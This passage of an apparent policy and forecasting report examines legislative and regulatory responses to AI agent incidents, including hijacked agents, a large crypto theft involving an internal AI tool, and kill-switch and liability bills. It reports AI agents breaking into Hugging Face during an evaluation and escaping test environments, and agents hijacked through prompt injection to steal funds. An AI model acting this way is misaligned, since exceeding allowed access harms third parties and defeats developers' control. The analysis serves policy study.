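The Cyber Resilience Act is the law most relevant to compromised agents. It covers vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. If attackers corrupted a coding agent that developers install on their computers, its maker would probably have to report the incident within a day. The law applies less clearly to a service that customers use only through a website. Its definition of a vulnerability is probably broad enough to cover prompt injection, though a maker could argue that a weakness common to all language models is not a flaw in its own product.

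The AI Act and the state laws require the company that developed the model to report incidents, but the company whose agent did the harm usually has the best records of what happened. If attackers hijacked a bank's payment agent, the model's developer might see only a series of ordinary requests. California's law also defines reportable incidents too narrowly to cover most thefts.

None of the rules in the table would clearly have required Binance to disclose its AI tool's role. The exchange had built the tool for its own use and is not a frontier developer. Another law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required financial firms in the EU, including licensed crypto companies, to report major technology incidents since January 2025, but these reports go to regulators and are not public statements.

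Better reporting would raise the chance of public attribution only modestly. CISA can protect the information that companies submit from disclosure. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed reporting form, which asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. None of the categories that Mascellino lists is specific to AI agents, so an official who wanted to know how often attackers hijack agents would have to read the descriptions of individual incidents.

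### The response to agents that nobody hijacked

The incidents that provoked the most activity in Congress in 2026 fall outside both model questions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Within days, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

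*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would allow a shutdown order in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. An agent hijacked to steal from a customer might fit that definition, since its developer did not intend the theft. But shutting down the model would also cut off every other company that uses it, including defenders, so revoking the hijacked agent's credentials would usually be a more precise way to stop the harm.

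In August, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI, with 29 signatures, and Anthropic, with 22 (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They called for hearings and asked how agents had escaped their test environments. They also asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and Anthropic what protocols it had introduced since its own breaches. As members of the minority party, they cannot compel the companies to answer.

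Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used his power as a subcommittee chair to open an investigation in early September. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to provide internal communications and technical information, and accused the company of leaving important details out of its technical report and giving outside investigators too little access. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

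Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Much of the discussion concerned who should pay when an agent causes damage, and Hawley's answer was "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought victims might already be able to sue for negligence or under product liability law. Ohm still wanted a clearer statute, because the courts would otherwise take a long time to settle the question.

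Ohm also pointed out that criminal laws on hacking traditionally depend on human intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts by itself. Intent is easier to establish in a hijacking, since the hijacker is a person who meant to commit a crime. It remains unclear whether the agent's developer or owner must compensate the victims.

The day after the hearing, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy presented the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes two tests for liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew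 or should have known that its agent could hack and had not taken reasonable precautions.

The developer's test would matter most after a hijacking. Leading developers already publish results showing that their models can hack, so they could hardly deny knowing this. A court would then have to decide which precautions are reasonable when no known defence stops every prompt injection. The operator's test would rarely apply, because a company that loses $1 billion through its own hijacked agent usually won't have known what the agent would do.

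A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could help a business that lost money when someone else's agent was hijacked, even if the business never used an agent itself.

### Courts and regulators

Existing laws also let people outside Congress act. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion broke the state's computer access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission. It did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If LASST wins, the ruling could make developers answerable for what their agents do during tests, but it would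 not necessarily help the victims of a hijacking.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Such investigations often end in a settlement that binds a company for 20 years. The FTC could therefore impose detailed security duties on one large developer long before Congress agreed on rules for all developers.

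Spain's data protection agency is also using its existing powers rather than a law on AI agents. According to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026), the agency is investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. EU law requires companies to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours, whether or not AI was involved.

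### The response to Binance

The Binance theft was a thousand times larger than the Colonial ransom, but it has led to much less discussion of AI regulation than the Hugging Face intrusion did. On 30 October, a day after the theft, Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, called for stronger accountability in the crypto industry (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to $6.3 Billion Binance Hack*, 2026). Binance had not yet mentioned its AI tool, so she had no reason to connect the theft with AI.

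US regulators also contacted banks to check their systems for unusual behaviour, according to iTnews' *Binance hack prompted US regulators to check in on bank systems*. They used existing powers quickly but created no new duty. Binance made its own changes, including retiring credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

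PYMNTS's *Crypto Lobbies for Looser Rules as Stolen Billions Disappear* (2026) reported five days after the theft that large crypto companies were still pressing Washington to loosen the rules on their industry. This may become harder once Congress examines what happened, but their lobbying shows that even a $6 billion loss doesn't guarantee that all the pressure will be for stricter rules.

The Binance theft had no highly visible victim and no obvious AI culprit. The exchange covered its customers' losses, so most of them had little reason to complain. The FBI blamed North Korea within days, which made the theft a matter of sanctions and law enforcement, as with NotPetya. Legislators could blame a crypto exchange, a hostile state or an AI tool that nobody outside the investigation could describe.

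The losses at Hugging Face were far smaller, but the responsible company was famous and had published a detailed account of what its agents did. The incident with the largest loss may not change AI law the most.

### What has become law, and what the midterms change

None of the congressional bills described above has become law. On 29 September, President Trump issued an executive order on "super intelligence", and several heads of leading AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes the commitment's testing regime as voluntary. Hawley objected that AI companies wanted an exemption from antitrust law and a chance to write their own rules.

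The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but their sponsors can reintroduce the same text. Democrats will then control both houses. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of their agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Waters would normally become chair of her committee, and other Democrats who signed the August letters will be able to do more than make requests. Hawley will lose his chairmanship but could still provide Republican support for a bill.

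The president can still veto legislation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. The midterms therefore greatly raise the chance of investigations and, to a lesser extent, the chance of new federal law.

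Reporting rules may be easier to pass than liability rules, because some companies want them, or at least want legal protection when they share information, and no industry is likely to lobby as hard for liability. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November for a ten-year renewal of the main US law on sharing information about cyber threats.

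### The odds of a government restricting a release

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel both gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

If these dates mean the end of each year, the forecasts imply a yearly hazard rate. The survey closed in June 2026, about two and a half years before the end of 2028, so

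rate until the end of 2028 = -ln(1 - 0.25) / 2.5 = 0.115 a year

That is an 11% chance a year. The same calculation gives about 18% a year for 2029 and 2030, and 16% a year after that. The panel apparently expected restrictions to become more likely at the end of the decade, but not inevitable.

The question's wording excludes some strong measures. On 12 June, soon after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Since August, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to withdraw a model after an incident would not count either.

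Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to these EU powers and to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether its maker may publish it. The September commitment is some evidence for a late restriction, but the June order is evidence that the US government will intervene quickly when it sees a threat to national security.

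An incident caused by a hijacked agent probably accounts for little of the panel's 11% yearly chance of a restriction. With a 4% chance of a strict-reading incident in 2027 and an assumed 20% chance that it leads to a restriction within a year, this route contributes 0.8 percentage points. Most of the rest must come from new capabilities, other kinds of incident or politics.

### Forecasts for the year after an incident

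The table gives rough odds for the 12 months after a $1 billion incident that meets the strict reading and, for comparison, for a year without one. The first three rows cover the US federal government, US states, the EU and Britain. Laws and rules count once the authorities adopt them, even if they take effect later, but guidance and voluntary commitments do not.

| Development within 12 months | No incident | After a strict-reading incident |
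|---|---|---|
| New binding duty to report incidents that involve AI agents | 20% | 45% |
| New law that makes developers or operators liable for harm by hijacked agents | 10% | 25% |
| New binding rule on agents' identities, permissions or approval steps | 10% | 30% |
| The US, Britain or the EU restricts a first public release on safety grounds | 11% | 20% |

The estimate for incident-reporting duties starts with a 65% chance that the victim is in a sector, such as banking or energy, where a regulator can already impose them. There might be a 55% chance that the regulator does so within a year, which gives a combined probability of 36%. If this route fails, there is a 14% chance that a legislature or another regulator acts, which brings the total to 45%. The response to the Colonial Pipeline attack suggests that an agency with the right powers can act in weeks, but the slow progress of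 CIRCIA, the federal incident-reporting law, is a reason not to expect much from Congress.

Rules on permissions are harder to write because they have to work for many kinds of agent. A regulator could require every agent to have its own identity, or a person to approve payments above a certain sum. Officials could start from the recommendations on separate identities and limited privileges that CERT-In and the Australian Signals Directorate have already published. If the chance that a regulator with the necessary powers acts within a year is 35% instead of 55%, and other routes add 10%, the total is about 30%.

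A new liability law has a lower estimate because it would create a clear loser with money to spend on lobbying. Even after an incident, the chance that Congress passes such a law is probably around 10%, and most of the rest of the estimate comes from the states. The EU has already adopted rules that extend strict product liability to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not need to prove that the maker was negligent. But these rules compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so they would not help a company recover stolen funds.

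The estimate for release restrictions is roughly double LEAP's yearly rate. A larger increase seems unwarranted because a hijacking usually depends on what a company lets its agent do, and delaying the next model would not fix agents already in use. The estimate would be higher if the incident showed that a new model was unusually easy to hijack.

The chance of at least one of the four developments after an incident is probably about 60%. It would be 77% if they were independent, but the same circumstances make all four more likely.

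The odds should be lower after an incident that meets only the broad reading, perhaps halfway between the two columns. The response to Binance supports lower odds, but the first five weeks are too short to measure how much lower. The new Congress has not yet met, and investigators have not published their findings about the AI tool. By October 2027 forecasters will know which of the four developments followed the theft.

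A new law could also affect later forecasts. If victims could sue developers, a company that lost money through a hijacked agent would have a reason to publish its evidence, and developers would have a reason to dispute it. Public attribution might become more common, and a question that relies on the victim's statement would then resolve "yes" more often, even if the number of hijackings stayed the same.

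### Whether incidents produce good law

Supporters of quick action can point out that voluntary measures often fail to spread until something goes wrong. TSA had published pipeline security guidelines for years, but it made reporting compulsory only after the Colonial attack. An incident also gives legislators evidence. Before July 2026, those who wanted to regulate runaway agents had to rely on laboratory tests, but at the September hearing witnesses could describe about 700 agents that had taken part in a real intrusion. Ohm told the senators that they could not wait years for a fully developed system of AI governance.

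The senators also heard proposals that would be useful even if the next incident differs from the last. According to LaCasse, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted developers to disclose their incident logs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees while a model is in development. Senator Andy Kim worried that legislators do not know how large the problem is because many incidents never become public. A duty to disclose incidents would help them find out before Congress chose stronger rules.

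The pipeline directives also show the drawback of regulating quickly. Operators complained that the second directive prescribed measures designed for office computers, some of which did not suit the equipment that runs a pipeline. TSA rewrote it a year later to specify the results companies must achieve and let them choose how. It also extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 12 hours to 24. One could count this as a failure, because companies spent a year trying to comply with poorly designed rules, or as a success, because pipelines had binding rules within three months and better ones within 15.

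Statutes are harder to correct than directives. If Congress had passed the Kill Switch Act in July, the law would have given the government a tool for stopping a runaway model but done little about stolen tokens or poisoned plug-ins. The bill responded to the most recent frightening event, but that kind of event is not the most likely cause of a $1 billion loss from agents. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues that the government should examine systemic failures as a step toward meaningful regulation. Such an investigation takes longer, but it could reveal that the same weak permissions lie behind several different incidents.

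Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst raised a different objection, warning that American restrictions could help China if it did not impose its own. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its economy. Peters and Ernst's objection is much stronger against limits on developing new models than against rules on agents' permissions, because a company can restrict what its payment agent does without slowing American research.

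Incidents probably improve reporting rules more than any other regulation. A reporting rule is fairly easy to correct, and it is useful even if officials have misunderstood the cause of the attack. A poor liability rule could discourage useful products, and a poor release restriction could deny defenders a model that attackers already have.

### How the form of the incident would steer the response

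A cryptocurrency theft is the most likely form of incident but perhaps the least likely to produce new rules on AI, because financial regulators would probably concentrate on how exchanges store coins and approve withdrawals. Rules on withdrawals might still protect against hijacked agents, since requiring several people to approve every large transfer works whether the request comes from a thief, an employee or an agent.

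If attackers stole data through a shared agent service, data protection agencies would probably act first. The Spanish case is an early example. These agencies can fine companies for weak security under existing law, but their main concern is personal data, so they might give less attention to an attack that exposed only passwords and source code.

An attack through a poisoned coding agent would resemble the SolarWinds attack. The US government could respond by changing what it requires of its software suppliers, as it did in 2021, and agencies could add rules on agents' permissions to the standards they already use. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, European officials would get an early report and a reason to investigate the agent's maker.

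A worm would put the most pressure on governments to restrict model releases, especially if the attackers had used a downloadable model. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it, so a government that wanted to control the next one would have to act before its release. It would face strong opposition. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban downloadable models, arguing that the models help defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, questioned that argument.

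Regulators would probably respond fastest to an attack on infrastructure, because they often have emergency powers and people notice at once when the electricity or water stops. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told the September hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed the default passwords. Gaudette said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. If a similar attack succeeded against one of them, officials could order every utility to change its passwords within days, but finding the money for monitoring would take much longer.
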